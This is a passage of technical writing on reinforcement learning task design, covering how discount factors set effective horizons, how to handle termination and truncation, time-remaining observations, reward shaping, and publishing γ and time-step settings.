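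A trainer can ignore the discounts that an environment supplies, or apply them twice by mistake. If the environment supplies 0.99 and the learning algorithm multiplies by its own 0.99, the combined discount is 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

The designer can instead make the episode end at random with probability 1−γ at each step. Setting the algorithm's own discount factor to 1 then gives the intended objective. Setting it lower shortens the effective horizon, but lengthening the horizon requires changing the environment or treating the random endings as truncation. Training is also noisier, because episodes vary greatly in length.

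### Endings, clocks and shaping

An environment that reports termination and truncation separately, as Gymnasium environments do, lets the algorithm bootstrap at truncation and not at termination. But someone training an agent can still merge the two signals or add a shorter time limit.

If the time limit is part of the task, the observation should include the time left. Showing the number of steps left is safer than showing the fraction of the episode left. With 30 steps to go and no discounting, the best action is the same whether the episode began with 300 steps or 1,000, but the fraction left is 10% in the first case and 3% in the second. Booth and colleagues' food and water task leaves out the clock. Trainers can remove a clock from the observation, and including one doesn't stop them from changing γ.

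For reward shaping, the environment can return the potential Φ separately so that the training code calculates γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the trainer's own γ. This avoids the mismatch described earlier, although changing γ can still change the optimal policy.

Others can recalculate the shaping only if they can tell it apart from the rest of the reward. Knox and colleagues judged that 8 of the 10 papers they examined used shaping, and none of those explicitly separated it from the true reward. They recommend defining the two separately and reporting the return with and without shaping.

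### Publishing γ and H

Publishing γ with the task fixes the objective for judging an agent, while leaving people free to train it with a different value. For example, someone who trains with γ = 0.95 on a task published with γ = 0.99 can measure the agent's return at 0.99, over the published horizon, and compare it with other people's results.

The published settings should include the length of a time step, and anyone who changes that length should adjust γ to match. For example, if an agent that made a decision every frame now makes one every four frames, a γ of 0.99 should become 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. Keeping 0.99 would make the effective horizon four times as long in seconds.

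Any switching points the designer has found also belong with the settings. For the running example, the entry might give γ = 0.99, no time limit and a single switching point at 0.803, as a warning to anyone who wants to train at a lower γ.
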